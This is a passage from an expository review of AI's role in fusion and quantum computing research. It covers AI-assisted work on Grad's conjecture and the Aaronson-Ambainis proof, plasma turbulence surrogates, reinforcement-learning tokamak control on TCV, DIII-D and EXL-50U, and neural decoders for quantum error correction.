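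In Landreman's second family, the rotational transform varies from surface to surface. In one example it rises from 2.2869 on the axis to 2.2878 at the edge. Even this small change means that surfaces with closed magnetic field lines lie among surfaces with lines that never close, the case where Grad's argument looked strongest.

Google DeepMind researchers, working with Landreman, then gave his paper and a list of its open questions to a small team of Gemini 4 agents. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) report in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* that promising candidates appeared within hours. Landreman's solutions still had *stellarator symmetry*, which means they look the same after a half-turn about a horizontal axis, apart from the direction of the field. The agents removed this symmetry from the first family by adding one term to the old field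 before stretching it. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and re-derived every result themselves.

Some press coverage gave Gemini too much credit. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, contrasts 59 years in which humans "stalled" with a few hours of AI. In those hours, Gemini extended Landreman's solutions, after the conjecture had already been disproved.

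Landreman's fields repeat twice around the ring, but most real stellarators repeat at least three times. In November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026) gave formulas for any number of repeats, again found using Gemini 4 agents. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, 2026) has since shown that smooth equilibria exist even in a tube tied into any knot with its ends joined.

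### What the exact solutions are good for

An exact formula is an excellent test for a computer code, because a programmer can enter the shape and pressure of one of these plasmas and compare the code's answer with the true field at every point. Comparing two codes only with each other can miss a mistake they share. Stellarator symmetry halves the number of coefficients a code has to find, so solutions without this symmetry test parts of the program that symmetric ones never use. For one family, Issan and colleagues also calculated the field just outside the plasma, which tests codes that work out the plasma's edge instead of taking it as an input.

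The researchers chose these fields because they have formulas, and nobody would build a reactor around them. The formulas leave out coils, turbulence and fast helium nuclei. In the November paper, the Google DeepMind group proved that all three of its new families are unstable. If neighbouring bundles of field lines swap places in a certain way, the plasma releases energy, so the disturbance would grow.

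The solutions also don't resolve the concern that Ruth and colleagues raised about current sheets in stellarator calculations. They prove that some asymmetric plasmas have smooth equilibria, but the shape a designer wants may not have one. Landreman calls it reassuring that smooth equilibria exist in principle, which seems about right. Wendelstein 7-X, the large German stellarator, had been running for more than a decade before anyone proved that such equilibria exist.

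### Learned models of plasma turbulence

Most AI used in fusion research does the more routine job of speeding up simulations. Predicting the temperature from the centre of a plasma to its edge requires calculating how much heat turbulence carries at each radius and moment. A simulation may have to repeat this calculation many thousands of times, using local properties such as how steeply temperature and density fall.

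In 2020 Karel van de Plassche and colleagues trained a neural-network surrogate called QLKNN to reproduce the output of QuaLiKiz, a simplified turbulence code. The training data were 300 million QuaLiKiz calculations covering a wide range of tokamak conditions. The team designed the training so that the networks would reproduce the threshold below which turbulence carries almost no heat. In simulations of three plasmas from JET, a large tokamak in Britain, QLKNN ran 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as QuaLiKiz, and the final temperatures and densities differed by about 1 to 15% from those obtained with QuaLiKiz.

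QuaLiKiz leaves out some of the ways eddies affect one another. GyroSwin, which Fabian Paischer and colleagues introduced in 2025, was trained on full turbulence simulations instead. It cuts the computation needed for such a simulation about a thousandfold and predicts heat flow better than widely used simplified models.

Because the plasma is stiff, small errors in a surrogate can cause large errors in predicted fusion power. Suppose the temperature rises fivefold from the edge of the plasma to the centre, and a surrogate puts the threshold for turbulence 10% too high. The predicted rise is 5¹·¹, or nearly sixfold, so the predicted temperature at the centre is 17% too high. At the same density, this raises the predicted fusion power there by almost 40%.

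The errors are usually worst for plasmas unlike those in the training data. A network fits a curve through its examples, and nothing forces the curve to follow the physics beyond them. The network still returns a number there, often with no warning that it may be wrong. A power plant's plasma will be unlike any that experiments have produced, so the training data have to come from simulations of those conditions, which nobody has yet been able to check against a real plasma.

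Pablo Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their predictions for SPARC. Their program fits a surrogate to a few full turbulence simulations and uses it to predict the temperature profile. It then runs the full simulation at that profile, refits the surrogate with the result, and repeats until the two agree. The final answer is therefore as accurate as the full simulation, even if the surrogate is wrong for other profiles.

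### TORAX and the SPARC digital twin

TORAX, Google DeepMind's plasma simulator, calculates how the heat in the nuclei, the heat in the electrons, the density and the current change over time. It can use QLKNN, a fast surrogate, for the turbulence. Jonathan Citrin, who led TORAX's development, is also an author of both Gemini papers on Grad's conjecture.

TORAX is *differentiable*, meaning it can calculate how a result would change with a small change in each setting. If an operator wants to improve a plasma by adjusting 50 settings, an ordinary simulator needs about 50 extra runs to show which way to move each one. A differentiable simulator can provide the same information in roughly the computing time of a few runs, and can do so again after every adjustment.

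In October 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and Google DeepMind announced a partnership to use TORAX to plan SPARC's operation and to train programs that control plasma in real time. The developers have checked TORAX against an older simulator, and the two agree well. This is good evidence that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but it doesn't show that SPARC's plasma will follow them.

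In January 2026 CFS also announced a *digital twin* of SPARC with Siemens and Nvidia. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep up to date with data from the real machine. CFS expects it to replace years of manual experimentation with weeks of virtual optimisation. This is plausible for assembly and maintenance, because a model can show that two parts will collide before anyone has made them. It is harder to believe for the plasma until SPARC has run for some time, because the formulas for SPARC's confinement time disagree and the machine has not yet produced data to show which is right.

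### Designing stellarators

Stellarators should benefit more from computation than tokamaks, because their designers have many more shapes to choose from. A typical design program describes the plasma's surface with dozens of numbers, computes the equilibrium, scores it and adjusts the numbers. One common goal is *quasisymmetry*, in which the field is twisted but its strength varies so that particles stay confined almost as if the machine were symmetric.

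Conventional optimisation already finds quasisymmetric fields very well. In 2022 Landreman and Elizabeth Paul used it to find fields with far more accurate quasisymmetry than any before. Engineers don't need to know whether a field can be both asymmetric and exactly quasisymmetric, which is still an open question.

AI mainly makes the search for stellarator shapes faster and wider. In 2025 the German company Proxima Fusion and its collaborators published ConStellaration, a collection of more than 100,000 stellarator shapes with their computed equilibria. Models trained on it can propose shapes that meet a set of requirements without running the slow physics codes each time, but designers still need those codes to check the proposals.

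A design can score well and still be too hard to build. The American stellarator NCSX had an excellent design on paper, but its coils had to be accurate to about a millimetre. Costs rose, and the US government cancelled it in 2008 with many of the parts already made. Designers now include coil simplicity in the score, so the search can help with this problem too, but only with the difficulties that people have thought to include.

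### Error-correcting codes and shorter circuits

Searches for quantum codes and circuits also run on ordinary computers, unlike tests of a decoder such as AlphaQubit 2 on a real quantum processor. Their results are easier to check than plasma designs, because a program can often determine exactly whether a code detects certain errors or whether a shorter circuit does the same job as the original.

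In 2024, Jan Olle and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for quantum error-correcting codes. Their program built an encoding circuit one operation at a time and earned a higher score the more errors the resulting code could detect. The codes it found were small, with up to 25 physical qubits and a distance of 5. In the same year, IBM researchers described a larger code, found through mathematical theory and a conventional computer search. It stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, while the surface code would need almost 3,000.

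AI has done better at shortening circuits. In most error-correction schemes, the operation that takes the most resources is the *T gate*. Algorithms need it, but codes such as the surface code cannot perform it directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum turns a circuit into a three-dimensional table of numbers and learns to break the table into as few simple pieces as possible. Each piece corresponds to one T gate, so using fewer pieces reduces the resources the circuit needs.

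On a standard set of arithmetic circuits, AlphaTensor-Quantum beat earlier automatic methods. For one type of multiplication, it rediscovered a famous shortcut that reduces the growth in required resources from n² to about n¹·⁵⁸ for numbers with n digits. For arithmetic used in Shor's factoring algorithm, it matched the best human designs. This saves researchers a lot of work but doesn't reduce the resources needed for factoring below what those designs already required.

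### How many qubits does factoring need?

The most widely followed estimate in quantum computing is the number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit (617-digit) encryption key. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume about one error per thousand physical operations and a million correction cycles a second.

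Part of this reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, while a million qubits for a full week is 168 million. The trade is still worthwhile, because a machine that runs for a week is much easier to imagine than one with 20 million qubits.

Gidney's twentyfold reduction relies on three main ideas. Approximate arithmetic, based on work by Clémence Chevignard and colleagues, needs fewer logical qubits. Denser storage lets idle logical qubits take up less space. Magic state cultivation reduces the resources needed for T gates. People developed all three, so little or none of the reduction is due to AI.

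In early 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published an estimate of fewer than 100,000 qubits. Most of that further reduction comes from replacing the surface code with denser codes, which need connections between distant qubits that most current chips lack. All these numbers are calculated for machines that don't exist, on the assumption that errors stay rare and mostly independent throughout a long run.

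### Where quantum speedups can exist

A quantum computer is useful only for problems on which it beats ordinary computers, and AI has helped narrow the search for such problems. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about how much quantum computers can gain on random data. Turturean (2026) proved it in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

The result concerns how many times a computer has to read from its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer gets one bit per read, while a quantum computer can spread one read over many positions. Researchers showed in 1998 that if a quantum computer makes T reads and then outputs yes or no, the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.

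The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the four-bit example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, some bit must have a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then simulate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value in the polynomial and repeating until hardly any variation is left. Turturean proved that some bit has influence of at least a constant times v⁵ᐟ²/d⁶, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree. The best previous lower bound for general polynomials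 shrank exponentially with d, which was too weak to make the simulation efficient.

The proof uses what Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, call fractional certificates. A certificate gives each bit of an input a weight, chosen so that changing the polynomial's value by any amount requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. Other researchers had already shown that a polynomial of degree d needs a total weight of only about d². The new part of the proof shows that any function whose certificates have such low total weight has an influential bit.

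David Turturean works at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup whose research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. PSI reports that the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of the run, and that the proof-checking program Lean verified it. The proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years, and doesn't know how much of the success came from the model and how much from PSI's system. A second proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), appeared the same month.

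The theorem rules out an exponential saving in looks for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. The input needs a rare pattern to allow such a saving. Shor's algorithm is unaffected because it finds a hidden repetition, and simulations of chemistry and physics mostly do not involve this kind of input. The theorem allows smaller savings, and it does not cover problems whose answers are more than a yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on random data for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks than a classical one.

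According to Aaronson, the proof excludes only a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted. He was replying to a computer scientist who had told a large audience on X that it had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". The proof doesn't change how engineers build quantum computers, but it suggests that researchers are unlikely to find dramatic speedups on yes-or-no questions about patternless data.

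## Experiments with AI control of fusion plasmas

Plasma control is a favourable test of the claim that computation can speed up fusion, because the physical laws are long established, simulators exist, and the task is mostly the engineering problem of finding good settings quickly enough. AI programs have also controlled plasmas in real tokamaks, so the evidence doesn't rest on calculation alone.

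### Holding an unstable plasma in place

Researchers call each run of a tokamak, typically a few seconds long, a *shot*. Designers stretch the plasma's cross-section vertically to improve confinement, but the magnetic field that stretches the plasma also makes it unstable. If the plasma drifts slightly upwards, the field pulls it further up, and the displacement grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall.

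A controller has about a millisecond to push the plasma back when it drifts up or down. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent shots on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, ended in disruptions. Vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions.

Sensors around the plasma measure the magnetic field but not the plasma's shape. In the conventional method, engineers first calculate which coil currents should produce the shape they want. During the shot, a program finds the plasma equilibrium that best fits the sensor readings and works out where the plasma's boundary is. This step is called *equilibrium reconstruction*. Controllers then compare the boundary with the target and correct the coil voltages. The usual type is a PID controller, which sets a voltage

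V = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

where e is the distance from the target and the three K's are constants. The first term pushes harder the further the plasma is from its target. The second builds up over time and removes small errors that persist, and the third damps the motion so that the correction doesn't overshoot.

Engineers often choose such constants with a linear model, in which twice the push produces twice the response. The model is accurate only near the plasma shape it was made for. This method works well in routine operation, but a new shape can take a lot of expert effort.

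### The first demonstration, on TCV

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) replaced this whole chain with one neural network. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs the tokamak TCV. The network read 92 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second.

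The AI controller learned in a simulator that calculates the currents in the coils and the metal vessel, and the balance of forces in the plasma. The simulator describes the plasma's pressure and current with simple curves instead of calculating how heat moves, which makes it fast enough for training.

The researchers expressed their goals as a reward. For each goal, such as the plasma current or the position of a point on the boundary, the program turned the error into a score between 0 and 1. It then combined the scores, giving extra weight to the worst one so that the network could not get a high reward by meeting one goal precisely while missing another. Breaking a limit, such as the one on coil current, ended the simulated shot with a large penalty.

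Training used two networks. A large one, the *critic*, learned to predict the future reward from each action, and a small one, the *actor*, learned to choose actions for which the critic predicted a high reward. Only the actor had to run on the machine, where it had 50 millionths of a second for each decision. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

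A controller trained in a simulator can fail on the real machine because the two differ. To prevent this, the researchers added realistic delays and sensor noise to the simulation. They also varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between simulated shots without giving the control network the values, so it had to learn to handle them all. They penalised the network for steering the plasma into conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. They then ran the finished network on TCV with no further adjustment.

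In the first test on the machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network. The network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and prepared it for shutdown. The typical shape error was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2, and the current stayed within about 0.5% of its target. Other networks, also tested on the machine, produced a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, an ITER-like shape in H-mode, and a "snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places on the wall. Their shape errors were between 0.65 and 1.6 centimetres. The tall plasma was so unstable that a displacement would nearly triple in 0.7 milliseconds, which left time for only about seven control decisions.

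The most striking experiment kept two separate plasmas, called "droplets", in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably have done this, but only with a great deal of design work. Their method needed a different starting state and a new reward. This is good evidence that AI can speed up controller design, although a direct comparison would need two teams to attempt the same new plasma shape, one with each method.

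Some of the networks settled slightly off target. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues addressed this by giving the network the error and its running total, the quantity used in the second term of a PID controller. They also changed the reward to encourage more precision, and shortened training by starting simulated shots at different stages or starting from an already trained network. In simulation, shape accuracy improved by up to 65% and training for new tasks became at least three times as fast. They report that experiments on TCV with the improved controllers confirmed the simulated results.

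### Steering around a tearing instability

A plasma held in shape can still cool. On surfaces where the magnetic field lines close on themselves, the lines can break and rejoin into loops called magnetic islands, which let heat escape. This *tearing instability* is a leading cause of disruptions. Predicting its onset from basic physics takes far too long to be useful during a shot.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict tearing instabilities, using data from past experiments on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. They used a magnetic signal to label each moment of those experiments as stable or tearing. The network learned to use the plasma's temperature, density, rotation and other profiles, along with the machine's settings, to estimate the chance of tearing 25 milliseconds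 later.

This predictor also served as the simulator in which a second network learned to control the plasma. The reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is the plasma pressure, scaled for the size, current and field of the machine, T is the predicted chance of tearing and k is a limit chosen by the researchers. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2 earns 2 points if its risk is 0.4, but loses 0.1 if its risk is 0.6. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until it gets close to the limit. It could change the power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma.

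On DIII-D, tearing destroyed the plasma when a conventional controller aimed for a pressure of 2.3, but the plasma stayed stable when the target was 1.7. Seo and colleagues describe four shots under AI control. With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the shot. With k at 0.2, the controller cut power so readily that the beams were already at their minimum when an instability appeared. It could not cut them further, and the plasma disrupted. The fourth shot disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the AI.

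The plasma survived in two of four shots, which is limited evidence. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, but argue that each shot provides more evidence than usual because the controller makes many decisions as the plasma changes. Those decisions help show that the controller responds sensibly, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would prevent a disruption, since all the decisions in a shot concern the same plasma.

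The Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) says that the method should speed up the commercialisation of fusion. The AI learned from a network fitted to old shots, rather than in the simulation of plasma physics that the department describes, so there is less reason to trust it in conditions that those shots did not cover.

### Controlling the shape without reconstructing it

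On DIII-D, the standard system corrects the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second and its vertical position 20,000 times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), mostly from the company Next Step Fusion, replaced the shape loop, including the reconstruction step, with a network that converted raw magnetic readings directly into commands for the coils' power supplies. Each network took less than a day to train. The researchers could test the networks at the end of shots run for other experiments.

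In one early test, the researchers also switched off the separate vertical controller, and the network held the plasma without it, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. The simulated plasmas had cooled during training because the simulator included no steady heating, and the real plasma had higher pressure. A second set of networks, trained with steady temperatures over a wide range, did much better. Over 11 shots on the machine, the better of two networks kept the average distance between the real and target boundaries mostly below 1.2 centimetres.

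The remaining error was in the height of the *X-point*, where field lines cross below the plasma and the exhaust leaves for the divertor. The networks typically placed this point within 0.4 centimetres horizontally but missed by about 4 centimetres vertically. Its height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. Subbotin and colleagues conclude that differences between the simulated and real plasmas were the main limit on precision, so more training in the same simulator would probably not have helped much.

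Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, then trained a network to follow changing target shapes and to work with missing sensors. They picked 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 recorded on DIII-D and switched the target at random among them every quarter of a second. In each simulated shot, every magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being disabled, and the network received no information about which ones were missing.

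The best-known result, an average shape error of 2.01 centimetres, was simulated for a single shape that the network had not seen in training. With 33 of 114 sensors disabled to match the real faults at DIII-D, the average error over all 120 shapes was 4.1 centimetres, also in simulation. A network trained only for that set of faults had an average error of 3.4 centimetres. The more general network is less accurate, but it needs no retraining when a different set of sensors fails. The researchers have not yet shown that it works when sensors fail in the middle of a shot.

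On DIII-D itself, the shape error was 2.6 to 3.4 centimetres in two shots. The researchers also ran their network and DIII-D's conventional controller in a second simulator, which was not used in training. The table gives average shape errors in centimetres.

| Test | Network, simulator | Conventional controller, simulator | Network, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma held in one position | 4.50 | 1.87 | 3.41 |
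| X-point 1.36 m from the machine's axis | 3.42 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| X-point 1.31 m from the machine's axis | 3.73 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The conventional controller was more accurate in every test. Sorokin and colleagues reply that engineers had tuned it for this type of plasma, and that their network's main advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors. That is a reasonable defence, and sensors may well be less reliable in a power plant. But the results in the table don't justify replacing a working controller to improve accuracy.

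### PACMAN and its five experiments

Most of these controllers began as separate projects, each with its own software. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework called PACMAN. It checks the incoming measurements, passes them to the AI models, turns the models' outputs into commands and applies safety limits before anything reaches the machine. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither. The researchers call this rule naive and note that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action.

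The five experiments all took place on DIII-D.

| Target | What the AI did | What the system adjusted | Calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and an insulating layer inside the plasma | Chose the heating by reinforcement learning | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Tearing instability | Predicted the risk; simple rules did the rest | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms |
| Bursts at the plasma's edge | Predicted them | Nothing within PACMAN | 0.2 ms |
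| Waves driven by fast particles | Recognised them; a simple formula did the rest | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Density and rotation profiles | Modelled the plasma; a standard optimiser chose the settings | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

Only the first experiment gives reinforcement learning full control. The others mostly combine a learned model with ordinary control methods. This is probably a sensible way to use AI on an expensive machine, because engineers can understand and limit the part that controls it. In the tearing experiment, one microwave source moves to protect the plasma when the predicted risk passes 10%, and a second follows at 20%. Farre-Kaga told Nuclear News that the model gave about 200 milliseconds' warning in one experiment (*PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). Conventional controllers detect tearing only after it has begun.

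The paper mainly describes the software, and the detailed results are in other publications. It shows that PACMAN can run several kinds of AI controller, but not how much each improved the plasma. A full cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, and the researchers say PACMAN is unsuitable for controlling the plasma's fastest vertical movements.

The framework seems to save time. In gHale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, Rothstein says that building it and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of days. This is one of the clearest cases of faster fusion research in these experiments, but much of the saving comes from well-organised software, which would also help with conventional controllers.

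### Were the comparisons fair?

A fair test would run an AI controller and a well-tuned conventional one on the same machine, with the same targets, many times in random order. None of the DIII-D experiments came close to that. Seo and colleagues report that almost every shot disrupted before they started using the AI and only two did afterwards, but in some of the earlier shots the tearing began before the AI would have taken over. They also did not show how a conventional controller would have done at a pressure between 1.7 and 2.3, where it might have prevented a disruption.

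The best comparison of AI with conventional control comes from EXL-50U. Xing and colleagues first tested controllers in simulation, on a plasma reconstructed from a different shot than the one used for training. Their network used about a third less coil voltage than the PID controller, but its accumulated error was twice as large. When they added an integral term, borrowed from conventional control, the error fell to less than half the PID controller's, with 15% less voltage.

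They then ran the network on the machine in more than ten shots. In seven they consider representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to the PID controller's, and it needed less effort from the coil, which is a modest advantage. The PID controller may also be a weak baseline, since it often lets the plasma swing by around 5 centimetres in divertor shapes.

Such tests are small partly because machine time is scarce. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to control how rotation and temperature vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Physics simulators predict these profiles poorly, so the researchers trained the networks on a model learned from about 16,000 past shots. In simulation, their method beat four other kinds of learned controller.

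Sonker and colleagues got two shots on DIII-D, one to control rotation and one to control temperature. The typical error was 20% of the target for rotation and 52% for temperature, which was already rising sharply when the network took over. They call these shots demonstrations, not statistical evidence. Time on DIII-D is "competitive and rare", they say, so AI can produce new controllers much faster than anyone can test them.

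### Did fusion output rise?

These experiments do not show that AI control has raised fusion power. The TCV and DIII-D work measured shapes, pressures and stability, in machines that do not run on the deuterium-tritium fuel of a power plant. Seo and colleagues compare their plasma with an earlier machine-learning experiment, using a stand-in for fusion gain proportional to β/q², where q is the number of times a field line near the edge goes round the ring for each turn round the tube. The new experiment had a much higher value, but its q was 3 instead of 4, which alone multiplies the result by 16/9, or almost 1.8. The researchers chose q, and the AI did not control it. They correctly note that tearing is harder to avoid at lower q, so keeping the plasma stable was still an achievement.

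Better control could indirectly increase output by letting a machine run safely at higher pressure. With the same field and current, raising the scaled pressure from 1.7 to 2.3 would produce (2.3/1.7)², or about 1.8, times as much fusion power. The AI-controlled shot with k at 0.5 achieved more pressure, added up over time, than the stable conventional shot.

Machine learning has also been used to suppress energy bursts at the plasma's edge, which can damage the wall. *Highest fusion performance without harmful edge energy bursts in tokamak* describes an experimental run on the South Korean tokamak KSTAR in which a machine-learning system adjusted extra magnetic coils and stopped the bursts within 1.7 seconds. "Performance" in the title means how well the plasma held its heat and pressure, not electricity or net energy.

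### New machines and self-heated plasmas

A trained controller is usually specific to one machine. The networks of Subbotin and colleagues also depend on how engineers have wired DIII-D's coils to their power supplies, and this wiring can change between experiments. Sorokin and colleagues list their reliance on a single tokamak as a limitation, but cite work by a group at the Chinese tokamak HL-3 on transfer between machines without retraining.

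The training method transfers to other tokamaks more easily than the trained controllers do. Besides TCV and DIII-D, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for three Chinese tokamaks, some of it only in simulation. Degrave and colleagues expect that a new tokamak could use their approach from the start, without the usual collection of separate controllers. This is plausible for magnetic control, because the simulator mainly requires the layout of the coils and the vessel, which designers know before construction. Controllers for tearing or temperature are harder to transfer because they learned from thousands of past shots, and a new machine has none.

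Researchers can partly test such extrapolation by predicting a result before the shot. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) did this for the end of a shot, when operators bring the plasma current down. Predicting in advance is a better test than fitting old data, but the experiments still used a familiar machine.

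A self-heated plasma would be a bigger change. On DIII-D, the AI can halve the beam power and remove much of the heat supply. ARC's plasma would supply about 90% of its own heating, so halving the external heating would at first reduce the total by only about 5%. The controller would have to rely more on the fuel supply, added gas or the plasma's shape, some of which act more slowly. It would also have fewer sensors and coils, because the blanket and shielding take up space around the plasma. A predictor that learns from disruptions also needs examples of them, and a power plant can't tolerate many.

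Subbotin and colleagues reply that a power plant would run in a much narrower range of conditions than a research tokamak. Engineers could train a controller thoroughly for that range, treat anything outside it as a fault and shut the plasma down safely. They also expect AI to share the work with conventional controllers. But the plan depends on an accurate simulator of the plant's plasma, and they say simulators must first become faster and more accurate.

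## Experiments with AI on quantum processors

Researchers can test AI on a quantum chip far more often than on a tokamak. The team that tried machine-learned control of plasma temperature and rotation on the DIII-D tokamak got two shots, while a superconducting chip can repeat an experiment tens of thousands of times. AI's two main tasks on these chips are decoding the error checks and tuning the control settings.

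### Why decoding has to keep pace

In the surface code, each check compares a few neighbouring qubits. An error changes the results of the checks beside it, and a chain of errors changes only the checks at its two ends. The decoder has to infer the errors from the changed checks. The standard method, called *matching*, pairs up the changed checks by finding the likeliest chains between them. It is fast, but it picks a single explanation and ignores that different types of error often occur together. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Decode in Parallel* that neural networks handle these combinations better, and can also learn quirks of a real chip that nobody has modelled.

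A superconducting chip completes a round of checks about once every microsecond. It can't pause for the decoder, because qubits pick up errors even when idle. Most of the time a late answer does no harm, since software can record the corrections and apply them to the final result. But for a T gate, the machine needs the decoded result to determine which operation to do next.

The original AlphaQubit, a neural decoder from Google, took 20 microseconds per round even at distance 3. If a computer with this decoder ran for one millisecond before its first T gate, decoding that millisecond would take 20 milliseconds, by which time the chip would have produced another 19 milliseconds of checks. If each T gate depended on everything before it, the second result would arrive after 400 milliseconds, the third after 8 seconds and the tenth after more than 300 years. With a decoder that keeps up with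 the chip on average, each result arrives after a roughly constant delay.

### AlphaQubit 2

Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) describe the second version of Google's neural decoder in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. For each check, the network stores numbers that summarise the check's history so far. It reads the results in groups of three to six rounds. Layers that update each check's numbers from its own history alternate with attention layers, of the kind used in language models, that combine information from checks all over the code. A final network turns all the numbers into a probability that the logical qubit has flipped.

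The researchers trained the network on many millions of simulated examples, starting with small codes and short runs and moving on to harder ones. They then trained it further for Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip, first on simulations fitted to that chip and then on some of the data recorded from it.

On the Willow data, which go up to distance 7, AlphaQubit 2 was about as accurate as the first AlphaQubit and more accurate than Libra, a strong conventional decoder. A smaller, faster version was slightly less accurate, but still more accurate than Libra and the matching decoder that Google had used in real time. AlphaQubit 2 therefore improved on the first AlphaQubit mainly in speed. Both versions of AlphaQubit 2 decoded recordings after the experiment, so neither corrected a running computation.

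The results at larger distances come from simulated errors. At distance 23, AlphaQubit 2 made 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per cycle, below the 10⁻¹⁰ that Senior and colleagues say is needed to factor a 2,048-bit number. Libra did almost as well in the same simulation, though more slowly. The simulation assumed better hardware than Willow, with a noise level that anticipates another improvement as large as the one from Google's previous chip, Sycamore, to Willow. At that noise level, each increase of two in distance divides the logical error rate by at least five, compared with slightly more than two in Google's 2024 experiment.

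The full network reached this accuracy, but a smaller version is the one that runs in real time. The full network takes up to 100 microseconds per cycle, fast enough for computers made of trapped ions or neutral atoms, whose cycles last around a millisecond. The smaller version takes less than one microsecond per cycle up to distance 11, running on Google's commercially available AI chips, known as TPUs. Its simulated error rate at that distance was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, about twice that of the full network.

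AlphaQubit 2, a neural decoder, may matter more for the *colour code*, an alternative to the surface code that makes some logical operations easier and may need fewer qubits. Conventional decoders for the colour code are either inaccurate or extremely slow. In simulation, AlphaQubit 2 reached 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per cycle at distance 27, while Tesseract, the most accurate conventional decoder, was too slow to test beyond distance 7. If this result holds up on real chips, it will make the colour code much more practical.

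### Other decoders, and one that closed the loop

Zhang and colleagues found a way to divide the decoding among many processors. They cut the stream of checks into overlapping windows, and a network predicts for each window whether the errors in its central part flipped the logical qubit. Two flips cancel, so adding up the answers gives the overall result. However, neighbouring windows might both count an error at the border, or both leave it out. The researchers avoided this by taking all the training answers from one consistent set of corrections and making the overlaps long enough.

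The network decoded data from Zuchongzhi 3.2, a Chinese superconducting processor, more accurately than the conventional decoders it was compared with, at code distances up to 7. A single TPU can reportedly decode distance 25 within a microsecond per round. This result concerns the speed of the classical computer, since no one has run a surface code of that size.

In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) went further in one respect, because the network's output controlled the quantum chip while it was running. They used 17 qubits of a 66-qubit processor for a distance-3 code. The decoder was a small neural network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. The correcting pulse began 550 nanoseconds after the measurement ended, well within the 1,250-nanosecond cycle.

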